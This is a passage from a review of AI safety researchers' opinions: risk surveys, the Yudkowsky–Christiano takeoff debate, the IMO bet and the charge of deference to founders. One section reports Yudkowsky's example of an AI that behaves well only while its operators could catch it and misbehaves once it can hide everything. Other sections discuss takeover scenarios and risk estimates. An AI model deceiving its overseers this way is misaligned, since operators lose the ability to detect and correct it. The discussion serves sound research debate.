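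In October 2021 Clarke wrote about what he would do differently. He thought the main mistake was asking very specific questions about vague ideas. Respondents may then interpret a question differently without anyone noticing, and the surveyors average the answers as if everyone had understood it the same way. He did not think better definitions would have solved the problem, because the field had not yet settled on categories that most participants would accept. The team had also asked why people worked on AI risk, dividing the possible arguments into "general" and "specific" ones. Some respondents rejected or misunderstood the distinction, and the team could draw no clear conclusion from that part of the survey.

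Clarke also regretted that the team had not preregistered its analysis by writing down its hypotheses and how it would test them before collecting answers. Researchers who look for patterns first and choose their tests afterwards will usually find something, even in noise. The team had mostly hoped to find something interesting in the data. They drafted one set of conclusions, learned from readers that these were flawed, and started again. Clarke thought they had been somewhat lucky that the patterns turned out to be fairly clear. Preregistration matters less for reporting that the median was 10% than for inferring what the wider field believes.

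For a future survey, he recommended first testing the planned analysis on about ten real or invented sets of answers, to see whether it could produce a conclusion. He also recommended including at least one person with survey experience, which the 2020 team had lacked. A survey specialist from the research organisation Rethink Priorities disagreed with his general preference for lists over sliders, and warned that adding many open questions can make people tired or annoyed enough to leave, and that those who leave may differ from those who stay. Interviews avoid some of these problems because an interviewer can fix a bad question after the first few conversations, before it spoils every answer as it would in a survey.

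### Public estimates

One reader who kept a database of published estimates found Bensinger's results surprisingly high in comparison, at about fourth out of fifteen. They were higher than the estimates of Carlsmith, Ord, Garfinkel, Christiano and Shah, and lower than those of the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Many of the lower estimates covered only the next century or only one kind of failure, so part of the difference was to be expected. Still, most of these people worked at the organisations Bensinger had surveyed, and the reader had expected the average of 44 people to fall near the middle.

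Bensinger suggested that optimists were more likely to publish. A scientist who calls a danger likely sounds more alarmist than one who calls it unlikely but worth attention. Pessimists might also worry about causing a panic, or about encouraging companies and governments to race. With so few public estimates, an optimist who happened to publish first could have encouraged others to follow. The reader had twice done something similar in private, giving unusually low probabilities to people who seemed likely to be put off by high ones.

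But if fear of publicity kept the published figures low, anonymous surveys should have produced high ones, but three earlier surveys did not. The reader listed a poll at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks, the 2016 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, and the 2020 survey. The first two are weak evidence about the safety field in 2021, because the first was old and the second covered a different population. The 2020 survey is much better evidence because it reached many of the same organisations and kept the answers confidential. Reluctance to publish probably hid some pessimism, but Bensinger's results are also high compared with what people said in confidence.

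### Surveys of AI researchers in general

In October 2023, AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The table compares answers to the survey's most general extinction question with those of smaller and more concerned groups, including the 59 specialists who answered before a summit in February 2026.

| Group | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
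|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment through AI | 5% | 16% |
| 2020 survey | Any existential catastrophe from AI | 10% | 23% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
| 2021 survey, Question 2 | Drastic loss of value because AI systems do not do what deployers want | 30% | 40% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment through AI | 40–60% | 51% |

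The groups differ less in their means than in their medians. The mean for AI researchers in 2023 was only 7 points below the mean for the 2020 respondents, and when AI Impacts asked them about loss of control, their median answer was also 10%. In the same survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Some AI researchers outside safety were therefore substantially worried too, though the typical safety researcher was more worried than the typical AI researcher.

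Grace's survey was better protected against self-selection than either safety survey. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not its risks, and the team paid respondents $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of machines smarter than humans, a result that a group of activists is unlikely to have produced. But Grace acknowledges that researchers give inconsistent forecasts when the framing changes and disagree so much that most of them must be far from the truth.

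Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction questions and cites critics who think such scenarios distract from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. An open question produces different answers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. It concludes that existential threats were not a general concern. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about false information, which 86% of AI Impacts' respondents considered a substantial or extreme concern. Grace adds that only 4% of the people the London team contacted replied.

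Field warns that survey results from only a few years ago may no longer hold, because ChatGPT changed many researchers' expectations. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon", so the 2023 estimates were the latest in the series. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was at least 5% in every published round since 2016, even as researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner. Between 2022 and 2023, their combined forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

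Opinion on what to do may have shifted more. In 2023 about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The questions were different, though, and a researcher who puts the risk at 5% might want a slowdown as readily as one who puts it at 50%.

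## How far researchers stood from MIRI on takeoff

Neither survey's published results include a question about how fast takeoff would be. Bensinger asked only how likely a catastrophe was. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked what form a catastrophe would take, and speed was part of only one scenario. We therefore have to judge how far other researchers stood from MIRI on takeoff from their answers to other questions and from what some of them said elsewhere.

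Disagreements with MIRI about the level of risk, the form of the catastrophe and the speed of takeoff didn't always go together, so a respondent's risk estimate is a poor guide to their view of takeoff. MIRI's respondents gave far higher risk estimates than other researchers in 2021, but Yudkowsky wrote that year that he would still expect everyone to die without a sudden jump, if AI advanced through many small innovations by dozens of competitors. Rohin Shah's relative optimism did depend on takeoff speed. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, quotes him as calling slow takeoff "definitely a crux" and as thinking that something would quite likely go wrong in a fast one.

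### The 69% who lowered their estimate

The 2020 team asked respondents whether their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario had changed since their first year in the field, and 69% (about 52 people, if all 75 answered) said they had lowered it. The scenario closely resembles Yudkowsky's brain in a box, so the lower estimates could reflect a large movement away from MIRI. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* warns, however, that respondents may simply have come to think other catastrophes would happen first. In that case, they need not have found fast takeoff, or any other premise of the scenario, less plausible than before.

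Suppose a researcher joined the field in 2015 and saw a 6% chance of "Superintelligence" and a 4% chance of all other AI catastrophes. Given that a catastrophe happened, the probability of "Superintelligence" was

6 / (6 + 4) = 60%.

A few years later the researcher reads *What failure looks like* and adds a 5% chance of the influence-seeking scenario. The conditional probability of "Superintelligence" is now

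6 / (6 + 4 + 5) = 40%.

A researcher's conditional estimate can fall by a third even if they think a fast takeoff is exactly as likely as before. Many respondents could have changed their estimates in this way, because most of the other scenarios had become prominent only in the four years or so before the survey. An unconditional estimate can fall for a similar reason, if a researcher comes to think a war is more likely to destroy the future before a hostile superintelligence could.

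The option also combined several claims. A single AI system had to have hostile goals, become capable quickly, dominate the whole world and leave a future with very little of what people value. Doubt about any one of these lowers the probability of them all. Imagine a respondent who thinks that, if AI causes a catastrophe, there is a 50% chance of a fast takeoff. The respondent gives a 60% chance that a fast takeoff would leave one system in charge, and a 50% chance that this system would have hostile goals of its own and not just obey a malicious owner. The answer for "Superintelligence" is then at most

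0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15%.

That was roughly the average answer in the survey, and this respondent thinks a fast takeoff is as likely as not. If the respondent later decides that a fast takeoff would probably produce several powerful systems, and lowers the 60% to 40%, the answer drops to 10% even though their view on takeoff speed hasn't changed.

A respondent's answer for "Superintelligence" therefore sets only a minimum for how likely they thought a quick rise to power was. Even the minimum is uncertain, because respondents were told only that the system "quickly" becomes capable enough. Someone who expected a continuous takeoff lasting two years might have considered that quick. The option's name may have added to the confusion. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett later thought it was probably a mistake to name one scenario after a book that describes many.

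The finding also doesn't show how much people's confidence fell. A researcher who went from 60% to 55% counts the same as one who went from 60% to 5%. The finding is good evidence that most researchers had become less confident in the scenario they associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but weak evidence that they had changed their minds about takeoff.

### Five optimists

More direct evidence on speed comes from AI Impacts' 2019 interviews, most of them by Asya Bergal and Robert Long. The interviewees included Christiano, Shah, Hanson, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bergal got the impression that all five expected a takeoff without a discontinuity. In her notes, she supports this with an essay by Christiano and quotations from Shah, Gleave and Hanson, but cites nothing from Davis.

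Shah disliked the term "slow takeoff" because the change might not take long "in calendar time". He meant that it would be gradual, with an AI twice as capable as a human coming first, then one three times as capable, then one four times as capable. He would be worried if, a few months after the first of these, somebody suddenly deployed an AI 10,000 times as capable as a human. Gleave saw little reason to expect discontinuous progress. He thought companies would have to solve some safety problems to make useful products, and that researchers had already begun to do so as they found they couldn't write down everything they wanted a system to aim for. Hanson didn't rule out the scenario he had debated with Yudkowsky, but thought many people still overestimated it. He had also noticed more people distancing themselves from it over time, which fits the 69% finding.

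AI Impacts chose its interviewees because they were relatively optimistic, so their agreement can't show what most of the field believed. One of the main reasons they gave for their optimism was that they expected progress to be gradual. Shah, for instance, expected AI systems to fail in small ways before they could fail in ways that killed everyone, and expected developers to learn from the small failures. Choosing optimists therefore tends to select people who expect a continuous takeoff. Interviews with five pessimists might have produced the opposite result.

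The interviews also show how poorly the two sides understood each other. Bergal had the impression that MIRI researchers expected human-level AI to arrive fast, perhaps discontinuously, and developers to patch over problems and carry on. Shah did not clearly understand why MIRI believed in a fast takeoff. He expected that hearing the reasons would move him towards that view, but thought it might not because he disagreed with MIRI about so much else. Christiano said that very few people in machine learning shared MIRI's strong intuitions about how hard the problem was, or even understood where they came from, and that most effective altruists who had tried hard to understand them had failed too.

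### From a week to four years

In June 2022 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, disputed the idea that the field had abandoned MIRI's view. He thought Ben Garfinkel's essay criticizing Yudkowsky's forecasts gave the impression that researchers agreed on a continuous takeoff. Habryka replied that this was "very far from consensus" among alignment researchers and that he still expected highly discontinuous progress.

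As far as he could tell, most estimates in the field of how long AI would need to vastly exceed human intelligence fell between one week and four years. He knew almost nobody who thought that going from slightly below human level to far above it could take twenty years or more.

The range of a week to four years includes both Yudkowsky's view and Christiano's, since the upper end is close to what Christiano called a slow takeoff. Habryka and the five optimists may have disagreed less about how long takeoff would last than about whether progress would contain a jump.

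Some people who cited Christiano against Yudkowsky seem to have imagined a much slower takeoff than Christiano did. One reader recalled reminding them that Christiano's slow takeoff resembled the industrial revolution at a hundred times the speed, which would mean a year and a half if the industrial revolution took 150 years.

Habryka doubted that the difference between a week and four years was crucial to the basic argument for AI risk. He is right that a misaligned system could take over at either speed. But Shah's and Gleave's reasons for optimism depend on developers having time to notice and correct failures, so the speed greatly affects the size of the risk.

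Habryka was giving his impression of the people he knew. He put the chance of catastrophe above 50% and wrote that many others in the field did too. In Bensinger's survey a year earlier, 18 of 43 people had answered 50% or more to the question about misaligned AI, so this was a common opinion but not the majority one. Pessimists may have been overrepresented among the people Habryka had in mind, just as AI Impacts had deliberately sought out optimists. His statement is good evidence that fast takeoff still had many supporters in 2022, but it doesn't show whether they were a majority.

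### What Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about

The most detailed record of the disagreement is an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano on 14–15 September 2021, which MIRI published with other conversations from that year. Yudkowsky first went through *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano's 2018 essay, section by section, and the two then argued in a chat room.

Yudkowsky did not recognise his own view in the essay, which describes a fast takeoff as a jump in annual economic growth from 3% to 3,000%. He expected growth to stay at around 5% until AI killed everyone within seconds. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep most intermediate systems from having large economic effects. For example, he said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy caused most of the remaining delay. Similarly, an AI that could build houses would face the laws that already stop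 people from building them. Christiano replied that AI could also improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips, and that it was unlikely that every country would refuse.

By the end, Christiano thought he had learned that Yudkowsky did not predict a company would suddenly appear with an AI that earned enormous profits, even though Yudkowsky thought one could suddenly appear with an AI that ended the world. Many ordinary economic signs therefore couldn't settle the argument. If growth remained normal, Yudkowsky could attribute this to regulation rather than to slow AI progress in the laboratory.

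They also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano proposed to measure how long AI takes to make the whole research community, humans and machines together, twice as productive. As an illustration, he imagined that one doubling might take 12 months, the next 6 and the next 3. If the pattern continued for ever, the total time would be

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 / (1 − ½) = 24 months.

After five doublings, a little over 23 months in, research would be 32 times as fast as at the start. Physical limits would eventually break the pattern, but the example shows that a takeoff can be explosive without a jump. Christiano argued that people would see the early doublings. If one system could improve itself beyond all human control in a day, another system years earlier could have done so in a month, and that earlier system would have taken over.

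Yudkowsky thought such reasoning ignored thresholds, and he again used his comparison with a nuclear pile, where a tiny change near the critical point makes an enormous difference. In his view, there may always be a slightly weaker system before the decisive one, but it might come only a month or an hour earlier and do nothing anyone would notice. He also rejected Christiano's measure because he didn't think anyone could say how fast AI research was progressing.

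An AI's behaviour could also change suddenly even if its abilities change only slightly. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing, and so has every reason to behave well because its operators would probably catch it if it didn't. Once it is certain that it can hide everything, it has reason to misbehave. Christiano had already described a similar change in his influence-seeking scenario, where systems cooperate until society can no longer recover from their failure. He therefore already accepted that control could be lost abruptly, but was not convinced that capability would jump.

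Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about investment. Christiano expected companies to be investing so much, perhaps trillions of dollars, that no promising approach would go unnoticed. Yudkowsky thought important inventions often came from outside the most crowded part of a field. Spending on the Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, was a tiny part of all spending on transport. He thought one group might similarly spend a billion dollars on the decisive approach to AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it.

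Yudkowsky saw DeepMind's AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as a case of this kind. Christiano thought it had improved so quickly because a large laboratory had taken over a problem from individual programmers, which could not happen again once the whole industry was spending heavily. He conceded that he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total research spending went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people would not or could not use AI for AI research, and then one day began to.

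In another of the 2021 conversations, several researchers argued over whether the history of technology was a useful guide. AI Impacts had examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused large, well-supported discontinuities. The group had looked for trends that might contain jumps, so ten events in 38 trends isn't a general rate. A reader who tried to calculate one got 24%. Shah argued that the starting estimate for AI should be lower, perhaps 5%. Bensinger objected to the method, arguing that someone predicting the effects of the first nuclear bomb should study physics and spend little or no time on steam engines. Shah answered that nuclear weapons depended on entirely new physics, and he saw nothing comparable in AI. He had the impression that Yudkowsky considered general intelligence a different kind of thing from what neural networks were doing. If Yudkowsky was right, we could predict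 little from gradual improvement in neural networks.

### What each would count as evidence

Both men were willing in principle to bet, and they spent much of the exchange looking for events they would predict differently. The table summarises what they said about some of these events. Codex was OpenAI's model for writing computer code.

| Possible event | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes steadily more useful in many industries | His main prediction | Possible, and ten years of it without AGI would surprise him only mildly |
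| World output grows by 10% in a year because of AI | Very likely before any catastrophe | Would resemble the start of Christiano's scenario, though his own view allowed it |
| Income from Codex and its successors | Smooth growth, perhaps doubling every year | Neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would greatly surprise him |
| A decisive system appears without any earlier system that could do nearly the same things | Contrary to his view | Allowed, and likely if AGI came soon |

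Christiano's predictions were easier to refute than Yudkowsky's. He accepted, for example, that he would be wrong if AI transformed the world beyond recognition by 2025. Yudkowsky explained that his confident predictions were about a later stage, after AI had risen far above the human level, and that the path there could be turbulent. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky could not then claim that events had surprised his opponents, because he had not said beforehand what he expected. The objection is fair, because a view that allows almost anything before the final stage may still be true, but earlier events can't provide much evidence for it.

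*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the one thing Christiano and Yudkowsky did find to bet on, which was whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for the world's best school students, in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They could not find a clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days" in which Yudkowsky was the one who thought something very unlikely.

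Christiano proposed to score the bet in bits. One bit means that an observer who had trusted both men equally should now trust the winner twice as much. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.

If no AI did, Christiano would gain only

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits,

because both had thought that outcome likely. He later added that neither of them had studied the question carefully, so observers could reasonably change their opinions very little either way.

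In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Readers of the bet argued over whether the result met every condition, but Yudkowsky had clearly made the better forecast. It is much less clear that this supports a fast takeoff. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. On that account, the medals didn't mark a sudden jump in ability. Christiano had mainly treated a gold medal as evidence that powerful AI would come sooner, and thought it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. One reader of the bet observed that people often confused the belief that AI would take a long time with the belief that takeoff would be smooth, because Christiano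 seemed to hold both. The medals are evidence against the first belief but only weak evidence about the second.

### Takeoff in 2025 and 2026

No poll of alignment researchers from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured opinion on takeoff speed. In 2026 the research group CaML asked a panel of 14 researchers, and invited the wider community, to rate 14 statements about alignment on an 11-point scale. The topics in *What is the alignment community thinking* range from the value of benchmarks to the effects of AGI on animals and the risk of vast future suffering. CaML meant the polls to start discussion, not to give a full account of the community's opinions. One reader objected that his answers could go from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on what the terms meant.

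Of the 59 people surveyed before the February 2026 summit on existential risk, the median respondent thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2033. But a date for AGI doesn't show how quickly AI would improve afterwards. In a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, one critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, and had given them memos advocating some of those ideas before polling them. The critic guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking in the field.

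Individual researchers have given more specific figures. In a debate published in November 2026, the AI researcher Ege Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Both thought the gap was not huge, and that even 20% called for serious plans. These figures depend on timing as well as speed, however. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so some of his doubt may be about timing rather than speed.

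Christiano's position has changed most visibly. He opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant a takeover in which AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots" and people would be no more able to stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

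A week later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He thought humans were quite likely to lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion, and he put the risk of takeover at "significantly more than" 10% if companies raced ahead without precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his message as a 50% chance of disaster if the industry presses ahead as fast as it can.

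Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that one reason Christiano gave for changing his view was that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which he thought might take six to twelve months, and he admitted that few people shared this view.

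These statements bring Christiano much closer to MIRI on how soon the danger could arrive, but only somewhat closer on takeoff. His illustrative doubling times from 2021 already described an intelligence explosion lasting about two years. He now worries about famous companies whose systems are already in wide use, rather than a secret project.

Christiano's prediction of a slow takeoff may still prove wrong by his own 2018 definition, which requires world output to double over four years before it doubles within one. At 3% annual growth, output rises by only about 13% in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled in the following year, the takeoff would be fast by that definition, even if every new model had been only slightly better than the last. If regulation or a shortage of factories delayed the economic effects for several years, the same advance in AI could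 count as slow.

Supporters of both views can find encouragement in recent progress. One defender of fast takeoff admitted that he was mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been so far, but said nobody on his side had expected a sudden jump until AI could do AI research by itself. He was willing to bet at two to one that the main predictions of Christiano's essay would turn out false. Another participant pointed out that world output had not yet visibly responded to AI. By Christiano's measure, takeoff had not begun, so nobody had had much chance to observe its speed.

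## The charge that the field deferred to its founders

Habryka's defense of fast takeoff in June 2022 was a reply to an essay by Ben Garfinkel about deference. To defer is to adopt a belief because someone else holds it, without assessing the arguments. A person's independent impression is what they would believe from the arguments alone, and their all-things-considered view also gives weight to other people's opinions. For example, a biologist might read the case for AI risk and put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, then learn that several experienced researchers put it at 50%, and settle on 25%. This is often sensible. But if those researchers also reached their figure by giving weight to other people's opinions, the biologist has learned much less from them than it seems.

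People who accuse the field of deferring to its founders may mean that everyone shares the founders' conclusions, that newcomers copy the estimates of prominent people, or that researchers disagree about details but share the founders' premises and reading list. A researcher who expects a continuous takeoff and puts the risk at 2% has not copied Yudkowsky's conclusions, but may still have learned from Bostrom what counts as a catastrophe.

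### Shared premises

Published critics who claim that everyone in the field agrees with its founders are hard to find; that impression is more common among outsiders. One newcomer who read Garfinkel's essay had wondered why so few people challenged confident predictions of doom within ten years, and had attributed this to reverence for Yudkowsky. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* spoke to 17 specialists, found more opposition to the standard views than expected, and thought the field "more split on many important questions than someone outside the field may infer".

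*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues in detail that researchers share premises. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER, both on the 2020 survey's list of organisations. They write about the study of existential risk in general, including pandemics and nuclear war, and trace its ideas to Bostrom rather than Yudkowsky. They call the dominant set of ideas the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs behind it. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond present human biology. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, which may require an enormous number of people. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the far future. Anyone who accepts all three will regard the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future as the worst thing that could happen.

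Cremer and Kemp write that the texts and thinkers within this approach "may vary in specifics but converge in their broad vision". They compare it to capitalism, which differs from country to country but is still recognisable. They read Bostrom's original definition as implying that humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Two researchers could both accept that conclusion and still disagree about the risk from AI, with one putting it at 2% and the other at 90%.

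Cremer and Kemp also give an example of how such premises can affect policy. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord ranked AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, but recommended research on aligned AI instead of delaying or stopping development. A British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, then repeated the recommendation in a report for policymakers. Cremer and Kemp suspect that both assumed advanced AI was either inevitable or desirable.

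Cremer and Kemp use citation counts as part of their evidence. By May 2021, Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers together had 1,046 citations, while a 2018 paper proposing a different way to think about such risks had 24. The gap is large, even though the older papers had more time to be cited. When Cremer and Kemp republished their argument as a book chapter in 2024, they still described the field as "currently dominated" by the same approach.

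This is good evidence that Bostrom's framework was influential, but weaker evidence that researchers took it on trust. Many may have joined the field because they already held similar values. Garfinkel, for example, recalled learning about population ethics and Bayesian reasoning from college classes and other reading before he met effective altruists or rationalists. Cremer had considered both possibilities in an earlier essay on effective altruism. In a 2019 survey, 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong, compared with less than a quarter of philosophers in a separate survey. Cremer thought effective altruists might be right about this, or might agree because of selection, shared reading or groupthink.

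Cremer and Kemp's claim is also hard to test. They call the techno-utopian approach an "ideal type", an abstraction that real cases match only roughly. A few dissenters therefore don't count against it, and Cremer and Kemp don't specify how much disagreement would.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, make a related claim about AI safety. They describe a single community with "clearly-defined shared values and methods of knowledge production", and they studied how its members sustain it through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a student society, joins debates about AI on web forums, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. One community has supplied the student's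 books, friends and career plan, but the student could still end up with almost any estimate of the risk. Ahmed and colleagues claim that the community shares values and methods, which does not require its members to reach the same conclusions.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their study as evidence that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks "epistemic monoculture". It proposes that researchers publish their materials and the results of adversarial tests, so that outsiders can check claims without trusting the people who make them.

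In *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, a group of effective altruists complained about hiring and funding. In their experience, people who called someone "value-aligned" usually meant that the person not only wanted to do as much good as possible but also accepted a set of philosophical, political and methodological views "packaged under the umbrella of orthodoxy". If employers select for such views, their staff will agree with one another even if none of them defers to anyone.

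By late 2025 critics were complaining about deference to current leaders as well as founders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with helping to draw them into the field. It warns of "an intellectual bubble where groupthink may be mistaken for truth", in which a few ideas can dominate everyone's priorities. Its main example is the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called this interest "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. That complaint does not involve Yudkowsky or Bostrom. In the week the article appeared, Google DeepMind announced that it was reducing some of its own work on mechanistic interpretability,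 so at least one large employer was willing to go against the trend.

Other critics reject the premises without alleging deference. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, examine the tacit assumptions behind arguments for existential risk from AI. Researchers can arrive at a mistaken assumption independently, so finding one doesn't show that they took it from a founder.

### Borrowed estimates

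In her earlier essay, which drew on her experience of effective altruism from 2015 to 2020, Cremer described deference to leaders more directly. She wrote that members trusted a small group of admired people, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Christiano and Hanson, because they seemed more intelligent and had thought about the questions for longer. A member puzzled by a leader's decision might keep quiet for fear of looking slow. Cremer acknowledged that the evidence was sparse and that other members' experiences might differ.

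In his essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued more narrowly that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of anyone else who was smart and had spent a large amount of time on the subject. He did not object to deference in general, and he thought people should read Yudkowsky's arguments. He wrote most of the essay after Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity" in April 2022, a post that treated human extinction through AI as almost certain. Garfinkel's own estimate for existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

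He suspected that many people were giving them far more, either directly or through "deference cascades". He was most concerned about newcomers, who might not know how much opinion in the field varied. Overestimating the risk could lead funders to neglect other dangers and cause needless anxiety. It could also make the community look like a cult and put off potential recruits.

A simple example shows how a cascade works. A founder publicly puts the risk at 90%. Three newcomers arrive one after another, each with an independent impression of 10%. Each averages the estimates already in circulation, then settles halfway between that average and their own impression.

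| Newcomer | Estimates already in circulation | Their average | New all-things-considered view |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Second | 90%, 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Third | 90%, 50%, 40% | 60% | 35% |

The third newcomer seems to have heard from three worried people, but only the founder was worried because of the arguments, so the founder's opinion was counted several times. If the first two newcomers had reported their independent impressions, the third would have averaged 90%, 10% and 10% to get about 37%, and settled on about 23%.

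Garfinkel suggested that people could do better by giving weight to the average view among smart people who had thought about AI risk for a reasonable time. The two surveys provided roughly that kind of average. He added that such a group might still overestimate the risk, because people who find the arguments convincing are more likely to spend time on them.

### Yudkowsky's track record

Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky deserved no special weight, citing six examples of what he saw as overconfidence. The table lists these examples and the main replies, most of which came from Habryka.

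| Garfinkel's example | Reply |
|---|---|
| Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. | He was about 20 or younger, and later disowned his writing from that time. |
| In about 2001, he expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. | The original text called this "only a guess" that depended on funding. |
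| In 2008, he was confident of a sudden jump by one project with little computing power. | Habryka still thought this approximately correct. |
| He treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive. | They were strong enough to establish the basic risk. |
| He relied on "coherence arguments", which infer from the mathematics of rational choice that a capable AI will pursue consistent goals. | He may never have claimed that the mathematics was enough by itself. |
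| He had not acknowledged this mixed record. | He had disowned the earliest views many times, and still held the later ones. |

To support the fourth example, Garfinkel cited the 2020 survey's finding that most researchers had lowered their estimate for the classic scenario since joining the field. He took the decline as further evidence that Yudkowsky had been too sure of his early arguments. The decline is good evidence of this only if the researchers had made up their own minds and had not merely switched from following Yudkowsky to following Christiano. Garfinkel was therefore treating established researchers as fairly independent judges, and his complaint about deference did not extend to the whole field.

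Habryka mainly objected that Garfinkel had cherry-picked the examples. Garfinkel had used the word himself, and admitted that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. Habryka was confident that he could use the same method to write a more damaging essay about any other leading effective altruist. He compared the nanotechnology prediction to a foolish school essay, and recalled believing at school that American surveillance would make the economy collapse.

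Garfinkel rejected the comparison, arguing that few people in their late teens or early twenties decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation because of it. He added that the old prediction closely resembled Yudkowsky's new one about AI. One of his defenders replied that Yudkowsky deserved credit for acting on an unusual belief, and that a student who held such a belief and did nothing would deserve more criticism.

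Both have a point, but they are judging different qualities. Founding an institute at 20 shows initiative and seriousness but does not make the prediction behind it more accurate, and Garfinkel was asking only how far to trust Yudkowsky's probabilities. The cherry-picking is a more serious problem. Six selected failures can show that Yudkowsky has sometimes been badly overconfident, but comparing him with other researchers requires their failures too, which Garfinkel had not collected.

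### Did people defer to him?

Yudkowsky does not ask people to defer to him, as Garfinkel acknowledged in his first footnote. In a later essay, "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky wrote that the field needed people who could have produced the same document without prompting. He was also certain that some of his analysis was wrong. His defenders pointed out that if everyone relied on his judgement, he would become the bottleneck in solving the problem.

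These statements respond to an accusation that Garfinkel had not made, since people can defer to someone who tells them not to. One critic thought Yudkowsky encouraged deference anyway, by presenting himself as the only responsible adult or the only person who notices things.

Garfinkel's best evidence was the reaction to "Death with Dignity". The post contained no substantial new arguments for its estimate, yet it alarmed many people, and he could not imagine it having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it. A defender answered that readers might have been responding to the hundreds of thousands of words of argument Yudkowsky had published in the preceding months, mostly in the 2021 conversations with Christiano and others. Another participant doubted that many people had read these, because they were very long and poorly organised and had no summaries. This participant added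 that someone who reads both sides can still defer to Yudkowsky on which is stronger.

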